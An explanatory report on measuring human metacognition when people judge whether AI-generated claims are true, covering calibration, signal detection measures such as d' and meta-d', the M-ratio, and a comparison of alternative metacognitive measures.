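# Measuring whether human confidence tracks accuracy for AI-generated claims

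## What does it mean for confidence to track accuracy?

Confidence tracks accuracy when people tend to be surer of the judgements they get right than of those they get wrong. They can then use their confidence to decide when to look something up. Here, the judgements are readers' decisions about whether to believe what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have written. These models write in the same fluent prose whether or not they are right. Psychologists have measured people's confidence in their judgements for more than a century, mostly in experiments on perception and memory, and treat it as part of metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. This report is about readers' confidence, not the confidence that models report about themselves, although *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies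 many of the same measures to models.

### The basic task

Suppose a person reads 200 short claims generated by an AI system, 100 true and 100 false, in random order. For each claim, she gives a verdict of "true" or "false" and then rates her confidence that the verdict is right, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). The experimenter knows which claims are true, so he can mark each verdict right or wrong.

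Psychologists already use this design with news. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) gave 500 people 140 headlines, half true and half false. Participants said whether they believed each headline, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not confident" to "very confident". They correctly judged 78.9% of the true headlines and 81.3% of the false ones. The procedure doesn't depend on who or what wrote the headlines, so it can be used unchanged for AI-generated claims.

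Researchers need to collect a confidence rating for each claim. Asking people once, at the end, how good they are at spotting false claims would be quicker, but Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a single rating cannot show why someone overrates herself. She may be reluctant to admit to a poor performance, or she may be unable to tell her good verdicts from her bad ones. Dobbs and colleagues suspect that a similar problem lies behind earlier reports of poor self-insight about false news, in which researchers asked participants after the task to compare themselves with other Americans.

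### Accuracy, calibration, bias and sensitivity

Say that the person calls 80 of the 100 true claims true, and also calls 40 of the 100 false claims true. She is then right about 80 true claims and 60 false ones, which makes 140 right verdicts out of 200, an accuracy of 70%. That figure leaves her confidence entirely open. Here are four ways in which people with exactly these verdicts might rate them:

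| Confidence ratings | Mean confidence | Calibration | Chance that a right verdict has the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every right verdict, 99% on every wrong one | 99.7% | Very poor: at 99%, no verdict is right | 1.00 |
| 70% on everything | 70% | Perfect | 0.50 |
| 80% on 100 verdicts (80 of them right), 60% on the other 100 (60 right) | 70% | Perfect | 0.62 |
| 95% and 75% on those same two sets | 85% | 15 points too high in each set | 0.62 |

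Calibration is agreement between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, gives the standard illustration, a quiz question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how probable is it that your answer is right? A well-calibrated person who gives a probability of 80% on many such questions is right on 80% of them.

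The last column of the table measures metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. The figure runs from 0.5, where confidence is uninformative, to 1, where every right verdict is rated higher than every wrong one.

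In the first row, which is Servajean and Servajean's example, the person is extremely overconfident. She is 99% sure of 60 verdicts, and all of them are wrong. Yet anyone who knew her habits could separate her right verdicts from her wrong ones without a mistake, because she says 99% only when she is wrong. The person in the second row says 70% every time and is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help in deciding which of her verdicts to check.

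Only metacognitive bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence whatever the accuracy, changes between the third and fourth rows. The fourth person's ratings are all fifteen points higher, but they rank her verdicts in the same order. It is useful to distinguish this bias from calibration, although Fleming and Lau list calibration as another name for it and Servajean and Servajean do much the same. A person might say 90% on verdicts where she is right 80% of the time, and 50% on an equal number where she is right 60% of the time. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, so she is neither over- nor underconfident overall, yet every rating is ten points off. Researchers can compare two groups' bias by how often each uses "very confident", but they need probabilities to measure calibration, because the phrase doesn't specify a success rate to compare with accuracy.

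A single score can hide how well a person's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Forecasters use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau describe a person who is right 60% of the time, and who says 90% whenever she is right and 80% whenever she is wrong. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8², or 0.262. Someone with the same verdicts who always says 60% gets a slightly better score, 0.24, even though only the first person's ratings distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

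The score's components explain that result. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus calibration error, minus resolution, which is how much the rate of correct verdicts varies across confidence levels. The outcome variance is 0.24 for both people. The first has a calibration error of 0.262 and a resolution of 0.24; the second has zero for both. Whether calibration or resolution matters more depends on the use. A doctor who acts on a colleague's "80%" needs the colleague to be well calibrated. But a listener can correct for poor calibration by learning how often a given person is right when they say "80%", while relabelling can't add information to ratings that have none, so there is good reason to measure sensitivity separately.

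### Evidence and a criterion

An accuracy of 70% reflects both how well a person can tell true claims from false ones and how ready she is to say "true". Signal detection theory separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard version. In this task, the person's internal evidence is how true a claim seems to her. True claims seem truer on average, but the evidence varies because some true claims sound odd, some false ones sound right, and her attention wanders. Plotted over many claims, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for false claims and one further to the right for true claims. The person says "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold, called the criterion.

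Stanislaw and Todorov's own example is a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child scoring 10 or more on a checklist. There the evidence is on paper. With claims, only the reader has access to it, so the researcher has to work backwards from two proportions: the hit rate H, the share of true claims that she calls true, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false claims that she calls true. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

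d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d' (say "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. For the reader above, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, with z-values of 0.842 and −0.253. So d' is 0.842 + 0.253, about 1.10, and c is −(0.842 − 0.253)/2, about −0.29. The curves for true and false claims lie a little over one standard deviation apart, and she says "true" on slightly less evidence than the midpoint. This leaning lowers her accuracy only slightly, to 70% from the 70.8% she would get with her criterion exactly at the midpoint.

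A leaning toward one answer can lower accuracy far more than that. Suppose another reader calls 98 of the 100 true claims true but also 60 of the 100 false ones. He gets 69% right, slightly less than she does. His d' is 1.80, well above hers, and his c is −1.15. He is much better at telling true claims from false ones but wastes most of that ability by saying "true" too easily. Advice to be stricter might help him a good deal but would do almost nothing for her.

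A negative c is not necessarily a fault, however. Half the claims in the experiment are false, which is hardly typical of what people read. If nine claims in ten were true and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the best criterion for someone with a d' of 1.10 would be about −2.0. That person would accept nearly every true claim and about 93% of the false ones, which would be the right policy given how poorly they can tell the two apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to test people who check AI-written work. It gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful it is to miss one compared with raising a false alarm, and it describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

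The sign of c can mean opposite things in different studies. Peh and colleagues count a hit when the person catches an error, so the "signal" is a false statement. Under their scoring, the first reader has 60% hits and 20% false alarms. Her d' is still 1.10, but her c changes sign, to +0.29. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula. Below, a hit is a true claim called true, and a negative c means a leaning towards "true".

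The formulas fail when the hit rate is exactly 1 or the false-alarm rate is exactly 0, because the z-value is then infinite, and short tests often produce such rates. When Stanislaw and Todorov wrote, the most common remedy was to adjust only the extreme rates, so that 100 hits out of 100 become 99.5 out of 100. They note that it may work better to add half a response to the count and one to the number of items whether or not the rates are extreme, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101. A second condition is harder to meet. Both curves must be normal and equally wide for d' to be independent of the person's leaning. Researchers can check this with graded ratings, but not with simple true-or-false verdicts.

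### Type 1 and type 2

Both d' and c describe verdicts about claims, so they belong to the type 1 question of whether verdicts separate true claims from false ones. The type 2 question is whether confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Dobbs and colleagues define hits and false alarms at both levels. A type 2 hit is a correct verdict given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is an incorrect verdict given with high confidence. If 80% counts as high confidence, the person in the third row of the table has a type 2 hit rate of 57% (80 of 140 correct verdicts) and a type 2 false-alarm rate of 33% (20 of 60 incorrect verdicts).

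The two levels are easy to confuse with AI answers because "correct" can apply to the AI or to the person. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answers and asked how probable it was that each answer was correct. They called these ratings human confidence. They found that correct answers received higher ratings than incorrect ones not much more often than chance, and they compared this statistic with psychologists' measures of metacognitive sensitivity.

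The arithmetic is the same as in the last column of the table above, but the quantity is different. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the AI's answers, which are claims, into correct and incorrect, so their statistic measures type 1 discrimination. If a participant gives a wrong answer a 5% chance of being right, her rating is low, but she is almost certain that the AI has made a mistake, and she is right. A type 2 analysis has to record that as a correct verdict with 95% confidence. *Beyond Accuracy (2025)*, which concerns the confidence of AI models, makes the same distinction between the usual machine-learning statistic, which measures how well scores separate positive from negative labels, and metacognitive sensitivity, which is about separating correct from incorrect decisions.

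### Splitting one rating in two

A rating of how likely a claim is to be true contains type 2 information, and a simple conversion extracts it. In *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks*, McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) told people that half of 60 general-knowledge statements were true, then had them rate their confidence in the truth of each from 0 to 100. On a scale like this, a rating above 50 becomes the verdict "true", with the rating as the confidence. A rating below 50 becomes "false", with a confidence of 100 minus the rating, so 20 becomes "false, 80% sure".

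The person in the third row of the earlier table might have produced her verdicts and confidence from these ratings:

| Rating that the claim is true | True claims | False claims | Verdict | Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 14 | True | 80% | 50 | 14 |
| 60 | 30 | 26 | True | 60% | 30 | 26 |
| 40 | 14 | 30 | False | 60% | 30 | 14 |
| 20 | 6 | 30 | False | 80% | 30 | 6 |

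Both questions can be answered from the same 200 responses. For type 1, a randomly chosen true claim has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one 76% of the time, again counting ties as half. For type 2, a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one 62% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is type 2, so reporting the 76% would overstate hers considerably.

Suppose another person with the same verdicts only ever answers 90 or 10. Her type 1 figure is 70%. But when her answers are split into verdict and confidence, every verdict has a confidence of 90%, so her type 2 figure is 50% and her confidence is useless for finding her mistakes. A type 2 figure also has to be interpreted alongside the type 1 figure, because a person who can barely tell true claims from false has little to base her confidence on. Meta-d' is designed to take account of this.

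The split makes sense in signal detection terms. The boundary at 50 is the criterion, and the boundaries on either side are confidence criteria, which divide the evidence into levels of confidence. A person with a bias towards high confidence has outer boundaries close to the middle one, so she often uses the ends of the scale. Each boundary also gives its own pair of hit and false-alarm rates. For the ratings in the table, d' is 1.08 when only a rating of 80 counts as "true", 1.10 when the boundary is at 50, and 1.03 when everything above 20 counts as "true". Two normal curves of equal width would produce similar values at each boundary, so the ratings provide a check on the equal-width model that plain verdicts could not.

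The conversion assumes that 50 is where a person would switch from "false" to "true". McKenzie and colleagues made that plausible by telling participants that half the statements were true. Without such an instruction, somebody who gives a claim 55 might still say "false" if pressed, and an answer of exactly 50 gives no verdict. There is also evidence that people use the lower half of the scale less carefully. Weber and Brewer (2003), in *The effect of judgment type and confidence scale on confidence-accuracy calibration*, compared a 0–100% scale with a 50–100% scale in face recognition. Calibration was better on the shorter scale, and on the longer one confidence was related to accuracy only in the upper half. Results from face recognition may not apply to AI-generated claims. If they do, the split would make people look less aware of their mistakes when they reject a claim than when they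 accept one, and part of that difference would come from the scale. Asking for the verdict first and the confidence afterwards removes the guesswork about the 50 mark, but requires a second response for every claim.

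## How does meta-d' turn confidence ratings into a score?

Meta-d' measures metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the verdict, would need to produce a person's actual confidence ratings. If a reader has a d' of 1 and a meta-d' of 0.5, her confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones only as well as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 0.5. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the measure in 2012 and give the full method in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014).

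### Why not just correlate confidence with accuracy?

A correlation would be simpler than meta-d', and two are common. Phi is the ordinary correlation between accuracy (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and confidence (1 for high, 0 for low). Gamma compares each right verdict with each wrong one, leaving out pairs with equal confidence ratings. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right verdict has the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong one does. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) cites a survey of 64 articles on metacognition from 2000 to 2008, half of which used gamma.

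Neither coefficient isolates metacognitive sensitivity. The signal detection model gives these values for three ideal observers, each with a criterion at the midpoint and each reporting high confidence when the evidence is far enough from it:

| d' | Distance needed for high confidence | Accuracy | Phi | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.79 |

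The second reader is like the first but more cautious about reporting high confidence. That caution lowers phi and raises gamma, so a researcher comparing the two readers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which coefficient they used. The third reader is better at judging claims and scores higher on both coefficients, although she uses her evidence no better than the others use theirs. A group that read AI answers about familiar topics could therefore seem to have better metacognition than a group that read about obscure ones, merely because its task was easier.

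### The type 2 ROC curve

The type 2 rates from the previous section are a better starting point. H₂ is the share of right verdicts given with high confidence, and F₂ is the same share for wrong verdicts.

On a scale with more than two levels, the researcher has to decide where "high" begins, and can try every possibility. Suppose a reader rates her 140 right and 60 wrong verdicts from 1 to 4:

| Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | H₂ if "high" starts here | F₂ if "high" starts here |
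|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 35 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 25 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots H₂ against F₂ for each of these cuts. If confidence carries no information, the points lie on the diagonal. The more the curve bows above the diagonal, the better confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The area under the curve equals the previous section's measure of metacognitive sensitivity, the chance that a random right verdict has a higher rating than a random wrong one. Here the area is 0.66.

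A cautious reader and a bold one use different parts of the curve, but the curve itself can be the same, which solves the problem of metacognitive bias. The area under the curve still depends on performance, though. With a fine enough confidence scale, it is about 0.66 for the two ideal observers above with a d' of 1, and about 0.80 for the one with a d' of 2. As Fleming and Lau note, somebody who can't tell true from false at all is right only by luck, and couldn't pick out the lucky guesses by introspection. The area also depends on where the criterion for the verdict lies.

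Applying the ordinary formula to confidence ratings gives a "type 2 d'", z(H₂) − z(F₂), which is an unreliable score. The formula assumes two normal curves, but the evidence behind right and wrong verdicts isn't normally distributed, because the criterion cuts each bell curve in two. Barrett and colleagues calculated type 2 d' for ideal observers who all had a d' of 1. At hit and false-alarm rates common in experiments, it varied from 0.40 to 0.95, depending only on where the criteria were.

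### From an ideal observer to meta-d'

Maniscalco and Lau calculate the type 2 rates that an ideal observer with a given d' would produce, then find the d' that would produce the observed rates. For example, suppose a reader has a d' of 1 and a criterion of 0, and reports high confidence when the evidence is more than 1 away from the criterion. The evidence is then centred at 0.5 for true claims and −0.5 for false claims. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

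Her "true" verdicts come from evidence above 0, and her high-confidence "true" verdicts from evidence above 1:

- On a true claim, she is right with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.6915, and right with high confidence with probability 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.3085.
- On a false claim, she is wrong with probability 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.3085, and wrong with high confidence with probability 1 − Φ(1.5) = 0.0668.

So H₂ is 0.3085/0.6915, or 0.446, and F₂ is 0.0668/0.3085, or 0.217. By symmetry, her "false" verdicts give the same rates. Together, d' and the criterion determine the whole type 2 curve, and moving the confidence criteria only moves her along it.

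A second reader gives verdicts of the same quality, again with a d' of 1 and a criterion of 0. His H₂ is also 0.446, but his F₂ is 0.326. He is highly confident about a third of his mistakes, where the ideal observer would be highly confident about little more than a fifth. To find his meta-d', take ideal observers with various values of d', place each one's confidence criteria so that H₂ comes out at 0.446, and see what F₂ would be:

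| d' of the ideal observer | Distance needed for high confidence | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The match is at 0.5, so his meta-d' is about 0.5 and his M-ratio is 0.5/1, or 0.5. An ideal observer with a d' of 0.5 would be right on 60% of the claims, while he is right on 69%. This difference in accuracy doesn't affect the fit, because H₂ is a proportion of right verdicts and F₂ is a proportion of wrong verdicts, regardless of how many there are of each.

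### Fitting the model to real ratings

In real data, the rates differ between "true" and "false" verdicts, there are usually several confidence levels, and no single meta-d' reproduces every number. Researchers therefore choose the value that fits best.

They begin by counting verdicts by type of claim, verdict and confidence level. If the second reader judged 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, his counts might be:

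| | "False", high | "False", low | "True", low | "True", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 101 | 208 | 383 | 308 |
| False claims | 308 | 383 | 208 | 101 |

H₂ and F₂ have to be calculated separately for each verdict. Barrett and colleagues point out that the overall values don't determine a unique meta-d', because different placements of the two confidence criteria can produce the same values.

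The verdicts alone give d' and c, by the formulas in the previous section. The researcher then calculates how probable the confidence ratings would be for a given meta-d' and a given set of confidence criteria. For a "true" verdict on a true claim, with high confidence starting at k, the model's probability of high confidence is

[1 − Φ(k − meta-d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(meta-c − meta-d'/2)]

where meta-c is the ideal observer's criterion for the verdict. There are similar expressions for the other combinations. The log-likelihood adds up the results:

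log L = Σ (count in the cell) × log P(confidence level, given the claim type and verdict)

A computer searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that maximize this sum, while keeping the criteria in order so that higher confidence always requires more extreme evidence. For the counts above, the best meta-d' is about 0.5. With the best confidence criteria for each value, the data are several hundred thousand times as probable at that meta-d' as at a meta-d' of 1. If he had judged only 200 claims, with counts in the same proportions, the data would be about four times as probable, so a short test can hardly show whether a reader wastes half his evidence or none of it.

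If the fit could place meta-c freely, the ideal observer might have a very different leaning towards "true" from the reader's, and the two would be hard to compare. To prevent this, Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c' = c/d', constant. The first reader in the previous section had a d' of 1.10 and a c of −0.29, so her c' was about −0.27. For a meta-d' of 0.55, meta-c is then −0.27 × 0.55, or −0.15. When the two curves move closer together, the criterion moves in proportion and divides them at a similar place. The theory doesn't require this rule. The fit could keep c itself constant instead, but a criterion that is moderate for widely spaced curves can be extreme for close ones.

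With four confidence levels there are 16 cells, and some may be empty because a good reader may never be both very sure and wrong. As with d', estimates become unstable when rates are close to 0 or 1. The remedy is also similar to the one for d' and is called padding, which means adding a small number such as 0.5 to every cell. Barrett and colleagues interpret this as a weak prior belief that d' and the criteria are near zero. Padding has little influence on thousands of ratings but can noticeably shift the result of a short test. Excluding people with extreme rates can also bias the result. In Barrett and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials per person, a strict exclusion rule lowered the average meta-d' because it removed more people at one end than at the other.

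Software can do all these calculations from a list of claims, verdicts and ratings. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python package that calculates meta-d' and 16 other measures. Its worked example simulates 800 trials from an observer with a true d' of 1.8 whose confidence uses exactly the evidence behind the verdict, so the true M-ratio is 1. The program returns a d' of 1.93, a meta-d' of 1.84 and an M-ratio of 0.955, which is below 1 by chance. The paper also reports that the package's estimates for individual participants can differ by up to about 0.14 from those of an older program, because the two search for the best fit in different ways.

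### Fitting a whole group at once

In a typical study, researchers fit each person separately and then compare the groups' averages. This gives an imprecise estimate of one reader's meta-d' as much weight as a precise estimate of another's. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a hierarchical Bayesian alternative that estimates everyone's M-ratio and the group's distribution of M-ratios together. Each person's estimate draws on both her own ratings and the rest of the group's data, and it moves closer to the group average if her ratings are sparse. The method gives a range of probable values for the group's M-ratio, not just a single best value.

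The method uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, so that 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. It needs a prior, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. Fleming chose one that roughly matched 167 people's results in his laboratory's perception experiments, but made it wider. As specified, the prior puts 95% of its weight on average M-ratios between about 0.14 and 7. That range is wide enough that the prior would hardly influence the results of a large study of AI-generated claims, though it could matter in a small one. The method also needs no padding, because the model can handle a count of zero.

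The hierarchical approach is most useful when each person can judge only a few dozen claims, which is likely if the claims take time to read. But it is designed for conclusions about groups. An individual's score partly reflects the other people in the sample, so it would be unwise to use it to decide whether that person is fit to check AI answers.

### Separate scores for "true" and "false"

A reader might be good at telling which of her acceptances are correct but poor at telling which of her rejections are. An overall meta-d' doesn't show this difference. Maniscalco and Lau's response-specific version fits a separate meta-d' to the ratings for each verdict. They tested it on a simulated observer with a d' of 2, whose confidence was noisier after one response than after the other. The overall meta-d' was 1.17, while the separate ones were 0.77 and 1.56.

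Fitting meta-d' separately for "true" and "false" verdicts could be very useful for AI-generated claims, because misplaced confidence in "true" leads people to act on an error, while in "false" it leads them to throw away a good answer. But each fit uses only part of the data, and Barrett and colleagues found the separate values less stable than the combined one. They proposed averaging the two values, weighted by how often the person gives each verdict.

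A more awkward problem is that the standard model assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, the separate scores can differ even when the reader's metacognition is perfect. Suppose the evidence varies more for true claims than for false ones. Some true claims will then seem so obviously true that hardly any false claim could match them, so very confident "true" verdicts will almost always be right. But other true claims will seem clearly false, which makes confident "false" verdicts less reliable.

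The effect can be large. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose confidence had no extra noise, with one curve's standard deviation 0.7 times the other's. The equal-width analysis gave a d' of 1.7 and an overall meta-d' of 1.47, for an M-ratio of 0.86. Calculated separately for each response, meta-d' was 2.40 for the response that went with the wider curve and 1.05 for the other. A researcher might wrongly have concluded that the observer had excellent insight into one kind of answer and poor insight into the other.

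The same ambiguity may arise in experiments with people. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020) analysed 35 students' judgements of whether a briefly shown picture contained an animal. The pictures were scrambled in one condition, and in the other they were clear but came so soon after an earlier target that the students often missed them. Accuracy was about 70% in both conditions, but confidence separated right from wrong "no animal" answers better in the second. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the paper showed that a wider spread of evidence for the scrambled animals could produce it without any difference in metacognition.

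Using confidence ratings to check whether the curves are equally wide is a weaker test than it looks, because the quality of those ratings is in question. Maniscalco and Lau simulated the reverse case, with equally wide curves and noisy confidence after only one response, and a model with unequal widths fitted the results closely. They suggest estimating the widths from separate conditions, in which instructions or rewards make people more willing to give one answer. Another option is to show a true and a false claim side by side on each trial and ask which is true, so that a difference in width no longer favours either answer. This is a cleaner test, but people rarely see an AI's answer next to a false version of it.

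### What an M-ratio means

An M-ratio of 1 means that the reader's confidence is as informative as the model predicts from her verdicts, but her confidence may still be of little use. For example, a reader with a d' of 0.3 is right 56% of the time. If she has an M-ratio of 1 and is highly confident whenever the evidence is more than 1 standard deviation from her criterion, she is highly confident about 35% of her right verdicts and 28% of her wrong ones. A reader with an M-ratio of 1 can also be poorly calibrated.

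The choice between meta-d' and the M-ratio depends on the purpose. Suppose two readers both have a meta-d' of 1, but one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2. Their confidence ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones equally well. Maniscalco and Lau call this absolute type 2 sensitivity, and it matters to somebody deciding which verdicts to double-check. The M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, because the second reader has more evidence but uses a smaller share of it in her confidence ratings. The M-ratio is more relevant to whether training could improve her confidence.

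Fleming and Lau say that an M-ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the verdict has been lost. This percentage is measured in units of d' and doesn't identify the cause of the loss. The reader may have forgotten some of her reasons by the time she rates her confidence, or her confidence may respond to something irrelevant, such as how polished the answer sounds. Maniscalco and Lau simulated such a loss by adding as much noise to the evidence for confidence as it already contained, and meta-d' fell from 2 to 1.07. But they stress that different mechanisms could produce equally good fits, which makes meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory". Fleming and Lau note, for example, that it can't distinguish noisier evidence from confidence criteria that shift from one item to the next.

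M-ratios can exceed 1 because confidence can use evidence that the verdict didn't. A reader may call a claim true, then remember before rating their confidence that the date in it is wrong, and give a low rating. Barrett and colleagues modelled evidence that keeps accumulating after the verdict, and meta-d' came out above d' in every example with equally wide curves. Fleming adds hunches and knowledge of other influences on performance as further sources of evidence. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* also raises the possibility that verdicts and confidence rely on partly parallel streams of processing. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* calls such results "superefficiency" and says they are not well understood. Treating a high M-ratio as a sign of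 exceptional self-knowledge without first checking whether people had time to reconsider would be a mistake.

Some M-ratios are extreme only because d' is small. If d' is 0.2, an error of 0.2 in meta-d' changes the M-ratio by 1. Researchers sometimes use the difference, meta-d' − d', instead, or take the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm makes very large values less extreme, but it is undefined when meta-d' is zero or negative, which can happen when confidence is no higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones.

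### What the model assumes

The score depends on all of the following:

- Every claim is either true or false, and the reader gives one of two verdicts.
- The evidence for a claim amounts to a single number, and both the verdict and the ideal observer's confidence come from that number.
- The evidence is normally distributed for true claims and for false claims, with equal spread.
- Difficulty is roughly constant, so that the differences in evidence within each type of claim are noise and not a mixture of easy and hard items.
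- Confidence rises with the distance between the evidence and the criterion for the verdict.
- The ideal observer has the same relative criterion as the reader.
- In the overall version, a single meta-d' applies to both verdicts.
- Verdicts and ratings are independent from one claim to the next, without learning or fatigue.
- The confidence criteria stay where they are throughout the test.
- So does the criterion for calling a claim true.

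Researchers now also apply the method to language models' confidence in their own answers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios of roughly 0.65 to 0.90 for three models on two-choice tasks. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) withdrew the M-ratios reported in an earlier version of the paper because the models had answered open-ended questions, which violates the first assumption. Without a two-choice answer, d' and meta-d' both had to be calculated from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forced the ratio close to 1 no matter how good the confidence ratings were. Asking readers to judge each claim "true" or "false" avoids that problem.

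Constant difficulty is harder to arrange. In a perception experiment, the researcher can show the same faint pattern hundreds of times, but claims have to differ, and a set of AI answers may range from the capital of France to the side effects of a rare drug. The assumption of a fixed criterion is also doubtful, because readers may want more evidence before believing a medical claim than a claim about sports, and an answer written to persuade may change how much evidence they want.

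## How trustworthy is meta-d' compared with other measures?

Few studies can satisfy every assumption behind meta-d', so it matters how wrong the score is when one fails, and whether another measure would do better. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested meta-d', the M-ratio and 15 alternatives on six large datasets from perception experiments. In one experiment, people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, and in another, which of two boxes held more dots. Rahnev expects the results to apply to memory and problem solving too, but none of the data came from people judging written claims.

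The rivals include the area under the type 2 ROC curve, gamma and phi, all described in the previous section, and the M-difference, which is meta-d' minus d'. Three more are:

- Mean confidence difference: average confidence on right verdicts minus average confidence on wrong ones.
- Meta-noise: an estimate of how much a person's confidence criteria wander at random.
- Meta-uncertainty: an estimate of how unsure a person is about the reliability of her own evidence.

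Rahnev created the other eight measures from the area, gamma, phi and the mean confidence difference. Each of these four was divided by the value that signal detection theory predicts for the person to give one new measure, and had that value subtracted from it to give another.

### Do the scores fall when confidence gets worse?

Rahnev left the responses unchanged but deliberately worsened a few of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point after a correct response or raising them by one point after an incorrect one. Among 70 people who had each judged 3,000 grids, the average meta-d' was 1.14 before the ratings were altered. It fell to 0.98 with 2% of trials altered, to 0.84 with 4% and to 0.72 with 6%. All the other measures got worse too.

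Because the measures have different scales, Rahnev divided each fall by the measure's standard deviation across batches of trials. With 2% of trials altered, the average fall was 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 trials and 1.04 in batches of 400. Sixteen of the measures did about equally well. Meta-uncertainty fell only a little more than half as much as the rest, probably because it is hard to estimate from few trials.

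Checking that a measure responds to corrupted confidence ratings is a weak test, because a measure can pass it and still respond to many things unrelated to metacognition.

### Easier items and higher confidence

Ideally, a person would get the same score on easy items as on hard ones, and the same score whether she tends to give high ratings or low ones. Rahnev tested both, and also checked whether people's scores stayed the same from one set of trials to another:

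| Measure | Effect of easier items | Effect of higher confidence | Agreement between alternate trials | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Area under type 2 curve | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Mean confidence difference | 1.81 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
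| M-difference | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Meta-noise (size only) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty (size only) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

Both effects are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table leaves out the direction of the effects for meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, for which a higher value means worse metacognition.

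Meta-d' on its own does no better than the older measures here. All five raw measures at the top of the table rise steeply when the task gets easier. Dividing meta-d' by d' removes nearly all of this dependence on difficulty but overcorrects slightly, so people's M-ratios are a little lower on easy items.

Ignoring how hard people find the task can produce a false finding. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of schizophrenia research in which patients seemed to have poor metacognition only in studies that had not controlled for task performance.

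Subtracting d' from meta-d' (the M-difference) works much less well than dividing meta-d' by d' (the M-ratio). In *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021), an analysis of a public collection of experiments with 6,912 participants, the M-difference fell by 0.17 for each extra unit of d' and the M-ratio by 0.08. People who choose their confidence ratings at random have a meta-d' of zero however good their verdicts are, so their M-difference is −1 if their d' is 1 and −2 if it is 2. The M-difference therefore makes their metacognition look worse as they get better at judging claims, while their M-ratio is correctly zero in both cases.

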